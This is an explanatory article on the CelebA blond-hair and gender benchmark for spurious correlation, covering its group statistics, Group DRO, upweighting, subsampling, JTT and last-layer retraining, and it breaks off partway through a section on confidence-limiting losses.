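# CelebA's blond-hair and gender correlation as a test of spurious correlation

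## CelebA and the blond-hair task

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels for things such as eyeglasses, a smile, blond hair and gender. Computer-vision researchers built the collection in the mid-2010s to train programs that describe faces. Since 2019 other researchers have used two of the labels, Blond_Hair and Male, to measure whether a program that has learned to recognise blond hair still recognises it on men. Blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs, so a program can miss most of them and still score well overall. The test is now a standard way to compare remedies for spurious correlation, in which a pattern holds in most of the training examples but is not part of what the program should recognise.

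### Where the photographs and labels came from

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA along with two neural networks, one that finds the face in a picture and one that predicts its attributes. The paper appeared at a conference in December 2015, so the dataset is usually dated 2015. The researchers, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, selected the images from an existing face collection called CelebFaces. The pictures show public figures and most were taken by professional photographers, so the collection is not a sample of ordinary people. The paper gives only round totals, but the laboratory's download page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 binary attributes per image, or about 8.1 million labels in all.

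Liu and colleagues divided the images by person. They used about 160,000 images of the first 8,000 or so people to train the networks, images of another 1,000 people to train a second-stage predictor, and images of the last 1,000 for testing. Later users kept this division and call the three parts the training, validation and test sets. Because nobody appears in more than one part, a model cannot score well on the test set by memorizing faces from training.

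The CelebA paper says little about the labels beyond attributing them to a "professional labeling company". Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that it doesn't describe how the company worked or estimate how accurate the labels are. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty judgements, draws on about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, the dataset's first author. According to these emails, 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the labelling over three months. The essay's estimate of about 70 images an hour for each worker looks too high. If each image was labelled once, 50 people working eight-hour days for 90 days would have needed to label fewer than six an hour each. The emails don't cover more useful details, such as what instructions the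 workers had for a borderline shade of hair and whether anyone checked their answers.

The Male label has the same origin. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) stresses that it records how a stranger classified the person from a photograph, not biological sex or the person's own account of their gender. "Men" and "women" here mean images with and without that label, and "blond men" means images with both the Male and Blond_Hair labels.

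### Classifiers, shortcuts and groups

A classifier is a program that takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of answers, here "blond" or "not blond". Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training means adjusting them on examples whose answers people have already supplied. A loss function turns each answer into a penalty, small when the model gave the correct answer a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Ordinary training then looks for the parameters with the lowest average penalty:

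average loss = (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image n) / n

Training a model to minimise its average loss over the training set is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training set, a figure that *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) also gives. Since every image has the same weight in the average, they supply only 0.85% of its terms.

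*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) defines an attribute as spurious if it is correlated with the label but not causally related to it. Whether gender is causally unrelated to hair colour is arguable, because people dye their hair, and women and men may well do so at different rates. A looser reading of "spurious" fits this case better, since being a woman is not part of what "blond" means and the correlation could be weaker or absent in another set of photographs.

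A model does not necessarily learn a correlation that is present in its data. When it relies on the correlated cue, either instead of the intended one or alongside it, researchers call this a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. They explain that such a model can pass ordinary checks because the test images often contain the same tag. Its accuracy drops only on pictures of horses without the tag.

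To catch this, researchers split the images into four groups, one for each combination of hair label and gender label. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy is calculated over all the images, so the large groups dominate it. A classifier that got every blond man in the CelebA test set wrong and every other image right would have an average accuracy of 99.1% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

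### How CelebA became a test

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset with a task and a metric for ranking methods. CelebA alone is only a dataset. It has 40 labels and, as *SwordBench* (2026) notes, no designated target among them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) supplied the task and the metric. It used Blond_Hair as the target and Male as the spurious attribute, kept the official three-way split, and reported worst-group accuracy beside the average. The paper's subject was Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and CelebA was one of three datasets used to test it. Group DRO uses the gender labels during training. At test time the model receives only the photograph, and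 the gender labels are used only to sort its predictions into groups afterwards.

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, give the size of every group in every part of the dataset:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
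| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The proportions are similar across the three columns, with small differences. About 24% of the women in the training set have the blond label, compared with 20% in the test set. The images were divided by person, as described above, although Chakraborty and colleagues guess that they were split at random.

Sagawa and colleagues call the two classes "blond" and "dark", but the second class contains every image without the Blond_Hair label, including people with brown, black or grey hair and people with no visible hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that more than 8% of the non-blond images show someone bald or in a hat, compared with about 0.05% of the blond ones. Other attributes also correlate with blond hair. In the same counts, about 46% of blond images have the Wavy_Hair label, compared with 29% of the rest, and by eye the short-haired people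 in the collection are less often blond. CelebA has no label for hair length, so defining groups by it would require new annotation. Gender is therefore one of several correlated attributes, singled out because a label for it was available and because people care about it.

A caption in the original paper describes the correlation in the training data as one that "does not hold at test time". That is right for Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. In its test set, they placed each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds. They could not do the same with CelebA because they had no way of producing more blond men, and its test set has nearly the same skew as its training set. A model can therefore still raise its average accuracy on CelebA by using gender, and only separate scores for each group can show where this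 lowers accuracy.

### What the correlation consists of

"Blond hair is correlated with gender" could describe several different situations, and the group sizes pin down which one this is. In the training set:

- 24.2% of women are blond (22,880 of 94,509)
- 2.0% of men are blond (1,387 of 68,261)
- 94.3% of blond images are of women (22,880 of 24,267)
- 51.7% of non-blond images are of women (71,629 of 138,503)

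Papers quote the third figure most, and it is easy to reverse by mistake. Although 94% of blond people in the set are women, three in four women in it are not blond. Gender predicts the label much better for men, 98% of whom are non-blond, than for women. If a model learns a shortcut from data with these proportions, it should be "man, therefore not blond" rather than "woman, therefore blond", which would usually be wrong.

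The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, puts the link into a single number. Write a for the number of blond men, b for blond women, c for non-blond men and d for non-blond women. Then

phi = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

and the training counts give −0.31. The minus sign means that being male goes with not being blond. On a scale from −1 to 1 this looks moderate, but the scale misleads when the classes are so unequal. Only 15% of the images are blond while 42% are of men. With those totals fixed, a dataset containing no blond men whatever would reach only −0.36. The correlation is thus close to the strongest negative one that these totals permit. In the test set it is −0.26.

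Labeling every training image non-blond gives the right answer on 85% of them. No rule that uses only gender can do better, because most of the women and most of the men are not blond. Labeling all women blond and all men non-blond is right on only 55%, since it mislabels the 71,629 non-blond women as well as the blond men. Both rules get every blond man wrong, so their worst-group accuracy is zero.

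The second rule, never answering "blond", is also a useful baseline for average accuracy, scoring 87% on the test set. Liu and colleagues reported 95% on Blond_Hair for their own system, an improvement of about 8 percentage points. Two of the older methods in their comparison scored 80% and 81%, below the baseline.

A classifier can pick up gender even though gender alone gives no better accuracy than a constant answer, because training minimises loss, which depends on probabilities. The usual log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that assigns every image a 15% chance of blond has an average loss of 0.421 on the training set. One that assigns 24% to women and 2% to men has a loss of 0.363, about 14% less, although both would answer "not blond" for every image.

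Gender can change a model's answer when a photograph leaves the hair colour in doubt, for example because the hair is sandy or the light is warm. Based on gender alone, the odds against blond are about 3 to 1 for a woman and 48 to 1 for a man. Evidence from the hair that multiplies the odds of blond by ten would therefore make "blond" the better answer for the woman but leave "not blond" the better answer for the man. The odds must rise about 15 times as much for the man as for the woman before the answer changes. If the hair looks equally ambiguous on both, this reasoning is correct for a model trained only to minimise average loss on data like these, but it makes the model prone to missing blond men. The calculation shows that training rewards the use of gender, but only experiments can show whether a trained network uses it this way.

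Some researchers now change the mix of images, which changes how well gender predicts hair color. *HSFM* (2026) follows *Decompose-and-Compose* in removing non-blond training images until the two hair classes are balanced, which leaves 12,426 non-blond women and the same 22,880 blond women. In that version 65% of women are blond, so guessing that a woman is blond is now right more often than not. *HSFM* also includes a harsher variant, made because the original has only one badly underrepresented group. It has 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, and only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women, so gender alone gives the right answer 98% of the time. All three versions are called CelebA or something similar, but their worst-group scores are not comparable.

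### Why researchers adopted it

Part of CelebA's appeal is that its correlation occurs naturally. The shortage of blond men came with the photographs, as skews in data usually do. In Waterbirds, the researchers chose the strength of the correlation themselves by placing 95% of each type of bird on the matching background. A natural correlation is a useful test because a method that works only on composite images is of limited interest.

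CelebA's size also helped. It has 162,770 training images, 1,387 of them in its smallest group, while Waterbirds has 4,795 and 56, so a method that needs to learn from the rare group has more examples to use. This advantage does not extend to the test set, which has 180 images of blond men, compared with 642 images in each of Waterbirds' two smaller groups.

CelebA already had labels for hair and gender, so researchers could form the groups without annotating any images. The images are free for non-commercial research, torchvision (a widely used software library) loads them with one command, and Sagawa and colleagues released their code with scripts for choosing other attributes. Some other pairs of attributes would have worked less well. According to *SwordBench*, 99.96% of the 6,642 training images with a moustache also have the Male label, which leaves about three without it. Blond hair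 is skewed enough by gender to cause failures, but the dataset has enough blond men for researchers to count those failures.

Gender also gave the test a social meaning that land and water backgrounds lack. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it by referring to models that learn spurious associations with demographic information, and fairness researchers were also using CelebA. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, lists uses of CelebA including fair classification, bias discovery and fair data generation, with gender, age and skin tone as the sensitive features. Misclassifying hair colour is harmless, but the hope is that the task can stand in for others where errors would do harm.

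Finally, ordinary training clearly fails on CelebA, and different remedies get clearly different scores. Bell and colleagues checked both properties across a set of benchmarks. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained model varied between groups with a standard deviation of 23.6 percentage points on CelebA, compared with 12.7 on Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracies of the 22 methods they compared had a standard deviation of 13.9 points on CelebA and 5.3 on Waterbirds. They also measured how much better a model predicts the worst group's test labels when it gives small groups extra weight, using the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to an ordinary model's. The value for CelebA was 2.39, the highest of all the benchmarks they tabulated, and the value for Waterbirds was 1.32. By that measure, the correlation accounts for more of the difficulty in CelebA than in any of the others.

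## Why ordinary training fails on blond men, and what Group DRO changes

Sagawa and colleagues set up the blond-hair task to test Group DRO, and explanations of why classifiers miss blond men usually start from their 2019 results. Later researchers got much higher scores from ordinary training than those results showed, but they confirmed that Group DRO needs regularisation, meaning limits on how closely a model can fit its training data.

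The 2019 experiments on CelebA used a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters. The network had already been trained on another collection of photographs and was then trained further on CelebA.

### A failure that training accuracy hides

Sagawa and colleagues first trained a network the ordinary way for 50 epochs, or passes through all 162,770 training images. By the end, it classified at least 99.9% of each training group correctly, so it got at most two of the 1,387 blond men wrong. On the test set it classified only 74 of 180 blond men correctly, or 41.1%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Average test accuracy was still 94.8%, which implies about 95% on the other three groups combined.

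A model's generalisation gap is the difference between its accuracy on its training images and on new ones. Here the gap was 5 points on average and 59 points for blond men. Scoring each group separately on the training images would not have revealed the problem, because the model's accuracy on them was nearly perfect for all four groups.

The usual explanation is that the network memorises the 1,387 blond men in the training set. With 25 million parameters, it can easily fit so few photographs through details peculiar to each one, such as the exact backdrop and collar, without learning anything that helps with other photographs. A new photograph of a blond man lacks those details, so the model's answer depends on patterns from the larger groups, where men are almost never blond.

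### How Group DRO works

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, the objective is

minimise over θ: the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

This objective is called "distributionally robust" because it guards against changes in the proportions of the four groups in future photographs. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss on every mixture, whatever the share of blond men.

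Other researchers had already used this objective for different problems. Sagawa and colleagues contributed a more stable way to train with it, which gives each group a weight and updates the weights and the network together. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
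3. Adjust the network's parameters by a small step that reduces the weighted sum of the group losses.

Here is one update with invented losses. The weights start equal, and η is 0.5, large enough to make the change easy to see.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.105 | 0.18 |
| Non-blond men | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.051 | 0.17 |
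| Blond women | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.221 | 0.20 |
| Blond men | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.45 |

The weighted loss is now 1.03, and blond men account for 87% of it. Ordinary training in effect weights each group by its size, so with the same losses blond men would account for only 8%. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the group weight for blond men to 0.66. Normally, though, the parameter step lowers their loss, and once another group has the highest loss, that group's weight grows fastest.

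An earlier algorithm picked the worst-performing group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it could be unstable. They proved that their gradual version converges when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but the method worked well on them in practice and added less than 5% to the running time.

### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

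Group DRO made no difference when trained under the same conditions as the ordinary model, with 50 epochs and default settings. It classified 100% of blond men correctly in training and 41.1% in testing, or 74 out of 180, the same number as the ordinary model.

When a network fits every training image almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, so there is little left to reduce in either the average loss, which ordinary training minimizes, or the worst-group loss, which Group DRO minimizes. The algorithm above then multiplies each group's weight by roughly exp(0), which is 1, so the weights stop changing, and the parameter steps shrink to almost nothing. The network misclassifies blond men only in new photographs, and as Sagawa and colleagues said in a talk, "group DRO only controls training error".

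However, ordinary training and Group DRO can both reach zero training loss and still produce different models. In the same comparison, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% under ordinary training to 76.9%, but it did not help on CelebA.

The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. One way to do this is to add an L2 penalty, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, to the loss. Fitting thousands of individual exceptions takes larger parameters, so a strong penalty discourages memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the default of 0.0001 to 0.1. They also tried early stopping, ending training after one epoch, before the network had seen any photograph twice.

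| Setting | Method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default, 50 epochs | Ordinary | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Default, 50 epochs | Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Ordinary | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | Ordinary | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
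| One epoch | Group DRO | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Every worst-group test score in the table corresponds to a whole number of the 180 blond men being classified correctly, so blond men were probably the worst group in all six runs.

With the strong penalty, the gap between the ordinary model's training and test accuracy on blond men almost disappeared because its training accuracy fell to 40.4%. The network could no longer fit every example, and minimising the average loss favoured the large groups. Its average test accuracy rose by a point. Regularisation alone therefore made the failure visible in training but did not help blond men.

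When blond men have a high training loss, Group DRO increases their weight until the network fits them better. Because the penalty keeps the gap between training and test accuracy small, most of the improvement carries over to new photographs. Their training accuracy was 93.4% and their test accuracy was 86.7%. Early stopping worked for the same reason. The training figures for one epoch are lower than the test figures in several places, probably because they include answers the network gave while still learning.

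Group DRO needs a gender label for every training image, so Sagawa and colleagues also tested it with imperfect groups. They withheld the Male label and used Wearing_Lipstick instead, along with four irrelevant labels such as Eyeglasses and Smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, about 8 points lower than with the Male label but well above the ordinary model's 37.8%. Lipstick recovered most of the benefit, but it is an unusually close proxy for gender in this collection.

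### Allowing for the size of each group

Even with regularisation, small groups tend to have larger gaps than big ones, so equal training losses can still mean unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance to each group's loss:

minimise over θ: the maximum over g of [L_g(θ) + C / √n_g]

Here n_g is the number of training images in the group, and C is a constant the researcher chooses by trying several values. The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where standard bounds on the gap shrink in proportion to 1/√n. When C is 1, the allowance is 0.027 for blond men and 0.004 for non-blond women. This adds 0.023 more to the loss on blond men than to the loss on non-blond women, so training continues to focus on blond men after the actual losses are equal. The same allowance would have no effect on ordinary training, because adding a constant to an average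 does not change which model minimises it.

On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%, which means it classified two more blond men correctly. The gain was much larger on Waterbirds, from 84.6% to 90.5%. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the difference to the L2 penalty, which had already made the gaps on CelebA fairly even across groups.

### Is Group DRO better than upweighting?

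A simpler remedy is to give small groups a larger, fixed weight from the start. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues tested, training draws from all four groups equally often. If there are as many draws as training images, each image of a blond man is drawn about 29 times on average, and each image of a non-blond woman about 0.6 times.

Every method in this comparison was tuned by trying several penalty strengths and keeping the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Ordinary training reached 47.8% on the worst group, upweighting 83.3% and Group DRO 88.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply giving blond men more weight. Adapting the weights during training added another 5.6 points, or ten photographs, which is not much given the sampling error for such a small group.

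Sagawa and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to prefer adaptive weights. Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, since one group may be harder to fit than another. With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights leads to the same model as Group DRO, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. In their counterexample, a compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on each of two data points, but every choice of fixed weights favours a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them. Upweighting can therefore fall short in principle, but the counterexample does not establish that it does so on CelebA.

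Both remedies reduced average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%, which is about 400 more errors on the CelebA test set. Group DRO recognised 74 more blond men than ordinary training, so it must have made roughly 470 more mistakes on everyone else, or about six for each additional blond man it recognised. That tradeoff is reasonable if the aim is even performance across groups, but not if the aim is to maximise average accuracy on these photographs.

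Using a spurious feature can improve predictions when new data resemble the training data, as CelebA's test images do, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected when a model relies on that feature less. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and dependence on a spurious feature for a class of regression models.

### Larger networks and smaller training sets

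If the problem arises because networks can fit every training example, larger networks might do worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used a ResNet-10, a shallower relative of the ResNet-50, and varied its width from 1 to 96. Width sets how many features each layer computes. They trained each version for 50 epochs with upweighting and the default weak penalty.

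With upweighting, the narrowest network could not fit all the training images and misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in testing. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose above 60%, so the largest networks lost the benefit of upweighting. Networks with ordinary training misclassified more than half of the worst group at every width, while their average error fell to 4.6% at the largest width. Increasing width therefore did harm only with upweighting, a qualification that later summaries sometimes leave out.

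To explain the result, Sagawa and colleagues built artificial data with 3,000 training points. Each point had noisy features that indicated its label and cleaner features that indicated a spurious attribute, and the attribute matched the label 90% of the time. A large model can fit all the points either by relying on the spurious attribute and memorising the 300 exceptions, or by relying on the noisy features and memorising every point where they mislead. Training tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters, and each memorised point makes the parameters larger, so it favours the spurious attribute, which leaves fewer points to memorise. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for the largest models. When the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious features with noise, larger models did best.

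The paper also proves a version of this result for a simplified linear model. If at most 1 in 2,001 examples break the correlation and the spurious feature has little enough noise, a sufficiently large model almost certainly misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. A small model trained with upweighting can keep that error below a quarter.

CelebA does not match the artificial data very closely. Relying on gender alone would leave exceptions in 45% of the training set, so it would not reduce how much a network has to memorise. The memorisation account works better if the network uses hair colour to classify women but tends to predict "not blond" for men, because then only the 1,387 blond men are exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues offer the account as a possible explanation, and note that a network might also prefer a spurious feature because it is simpler, even if it is no less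 noisy.

This argument motivated a test of subsampling, which discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On CelebA this leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. Half of the remaining men are blond, so a network can no longer reduce how much it must memorise by predicting that men are not blond. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network, which used all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

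Neither average is impressive, since an accuracy of about 89% is barely above the 87% a model would get by never answering "blond". The result shows that a network needs little data to treat the four groups more evenly, but these networks, which were small or trained on little data, also lost considerable average accuracy.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The clearest evidence that regularisation matters comes from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which compared seven methods on CelebA and three other datasets. With only a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 10.3 points for Group DRO and 12 for upweighting by group, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

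Theory supports the same conclusion. When a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, long training without regularisation leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest points on either side. Giving a point more weight does not move that boundary, but deleting the point may. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the results showing weights to be ineffective all concern losses with an exponential tail. The log loss normally used on CelebA is one of these, so the limitation may come from the loss as much as from upweighting itself.

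The scores themselves have changed more. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five runs of each, and reported these worst-group accuracies on CelebA:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 3.7 |
| Upweighting by group | 84.3% | 1.8 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 1.1 |

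Group DRO still came first, but its lead over upweighting had shrunk to 2.6 points, and the three methods that used gender labels in training did not differ significantly. Surprisingly, ordinary training scored 32 points above the tuned score from 2019 with the same type of network. Its best runs combined the strong penalty of 0.1 with a learning rate ten times higher than in the 2019 strong-penalty runs, which may explain part of the difference.

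That higher score still depends on gender labels, because Idrissi and colleagues chose both the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points on average across the four datasets. Other researchers still get low scores. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45% for ordinary training and 80% for Group DRO with full group labels. Ordinary training usually does worse on blond men than methods that balance the groups, but figures such as 41.1% depend on the training setup.

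In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network under ordinary training. On the blond-hair task, larger networks were neither clearly better nor clearly worse for the worst group. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for ordinary training in 2020, so their warning about large networks does not apply to training in general.

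LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, then showed that larger networks can help. They balanced the two hair classes without using gender labels and trained for about three times as many steps as usual. Upweighting blond images eventually made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA, which they attribute to overfitting on the few blond men. Discarding non-blond images until the classes were equal avoided the collapse and reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. With the classes balanced in this way, larger versions of ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent pretrained network, did better on the worst group even after they fitted every training image. With ResNets, balancing raised the scores but size made little difference. The harm Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 thus seems to depend on the combination of network, starting point and weighting.

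Memorisation also proved easier to repair than the early experiments suggested. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, showed that retraining the final layer or moving the decision threshold after training can improve worst-group results in large networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 88.3% on CelebA from refitting only the final layer on validation images with equal numbers from each group. The validation set has only 182 blond men, too few to teach a network from scratch what blond hair looks like on a man. The network must already have learned most of the necessary features in ordinary training, and the final layer was combining them badly. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that such gains come mainly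 from the better balance between groups, rather than from any special property of retraining on new images.

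## Methods that need fewer gender labels or none

Group DRO needs a gender label for every one of CelebA's 162,770 training images. CelebA comes with those labels, but for most image collections someone would have to identify gender as the attribute to record and then add the labels by hand. Since 2020 researchers have proposed many methods that train without gender labels, and the better ones come within a few points of Group DRO. Most of them still use gender labels on the validation images to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and their scores drop sharply without those labels. The best recent methods that use no gender labels at any stage score about 85% on the worst group.

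### Training twice

An ordinarily trained model misses many blond men, so its own mistakes are a rough guide to where they are in the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a method, usually shortened to JTT (this is a different Liu from the one who introduced CelebA):

1. Train a network the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. List every training image that it gets wrong.
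3. Build a new training set that contains each listed image many times and every other image once.
4. Train a second network on the new set the ordinary way, and keep only this one.

The first round has to be short, because after long training the network fits nearly every image and the list is almost empty.

JTT reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy and 88.0% average accuracy. In the same comparison, ordinary training reached 47.2% and 95.6%, and Group DRO reached 88.9% and 92.9%. JTT therefore closed about four-fifths of the worst-group gap between ordinary training and Group DRO without using gender labels in training, but it lost more average accuracy than Group DRO did.

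Liu and colleagues then used the gender labels to check who was on the list. It included 94.7% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only 9.4% of it, which implies a list of about 14,000 images. Blond women's share of the list was 5.4 times their share of the training set, so they must have filled about three-quarters of it, and nearly half of all the blond women in the training set must have been on it. The first network often missed blond hair, especially on men. The researchers suggest this is because blond images are rare, at 15% of the total.

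On CelebA, JTT therefore mostly shows the network more blond hair. If each listed image appears 50 times in the new training set, about 72% of the second network's training images show blond people, up from 15%, and the share showing blond men rises from under 1% to about 8%. A network trained on that mix will tend to predict "blond" too often, which probably explains the low average accuracy of 88.0%, only about a percentage point above what a model gets by never predicting "blond".

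Which individual images are on the list apparently matters little. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced every listed image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Keeping JTT's list fixed seems to matter. An older method, CVaR DRO, recalculates which images have the highest loss at every step and trains on those. Its best setting on CelebA used the 0.85% of images with the highest loss. Blond men also make up 0.85% of the images, but only about 13% of them were in that fraction. CVaR DRO scored 64.4% on the worst group and 82.5% on average. JTT also got worse on Waterbirds when the researchers updated its list every 10 or 20 epochs, which they could not fully explain.

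### Refitting only the last layer

The final layer of a network is a simple weighted sum. In a ResNet-50, the earlier layers turn a photograph into 2,048 numbers called features, and the final layer combines them into a score:

score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₂₀₄₈ × feature 2,048 + b

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains the whole network the ordinary way and then retrains only its final layer. For the retraining, researchers take all 182 images of blond men from the validation set and draw 182 images from each of the other three groups. They discard the final layer's old weights and fit new ones to this balanced set of 728 images.

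Half of the men and half of the women in the balanced set are blond, so gender does not help predict hair colour there. The new layer therefore does no better by giving weight to any of the 2,048 features that respond to a beard or a jawline, while features that respond to hair are as useful as before.

DFR has an average accuracy of 91.3%, alongside its 88.3% on the worst group, according to the comparison by Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) in *SAGE*. It needs no gender labels on the training set, but it relies more on the validation labels than JTT does, because it fits part of the model to them.

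The result also depends on repeating the fit on several random draws from the larger groups and on adding an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them to zero. When Luo and colleagues used a single draw and no ℓ1 penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 62.8%. They attribute part of the shortfall to chance in which majority images are drawn. Overfitting may also contribute, since the layer has nearly three times as many weights as there are images to fit.

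### Dropping images until the groups are equal

The simplest remedy is subsampling, which discards images from the larger groups. Although this removes 97% of the training data, subsampling reached 85.6% accuracy on the worst group in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, little more than a percentage point below Group DRO. Its average accuracy was about 89% on the smaller network that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2020.

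Discarding images works because the network already has general visual features from its earlier training, and learning to recognise blond hair from them is not hard. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, found the method "surprisingly competitive" on several benchmarks and complained that earlier comparisons had often left it out. It takes about one line of code and has no settings of its own to tune.

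They object that cutting every group to the same size wastes most of the data. Drawing a new subset for each epoch lets the network train on more images from the large groups, but it also repeats the same few blond men every time. Their alternative requires only that the proportion of women be the same among blond and non-blond images, whatever that proportion is. This is a weaker condition than equal group sizes, but it is enough to ensure that gender carries no information about hair colour. For each class, they make a version of the dataset that keeps all of that class and remove images from the other class until its gender mix matches.

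CelebA's group sizes show how many more images this method keeps. One version keeps all 24,267 blond images, of which 94.3% are of women. To give the non-blond images the same mix, it keeps all 71,629 women but only about 4,340 of the 66,874 men. The other version keeps every non-blond image and all 1,387 blond men, but only about 1,490 of the 22,880 blond women. Each version trains a separate output of a shared network, so training uses every image at least once. Qraitem and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points over other sampling methods for underrepresented groups across four benchmarks.

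All of these schemes need a gender label for every training image. Balancing only the two hair classes needs none, and LaBonte and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% with it. It helps because it raises the share of men who are blond from about 2% in the original training set to about 11%. But about 65% of the women are then blond, so gender still helps predict hair color.

### Stopping the model from growing too confident

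The remaining approach changes the loss function. Suppose the network gives each image a score, positive for "blond" and negative for "not blond". The margin m is the score with its sign adjusted so that it is positive when the answer is right, and the log loss is then

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

An image's loss keeps falling as its margin m grows but never reaches zero, so ordinary training always pushes toward more confidence. However, the image's influence on training, which is the size of the loss's slope, is 1 / (1 + e^m). This influence is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller.

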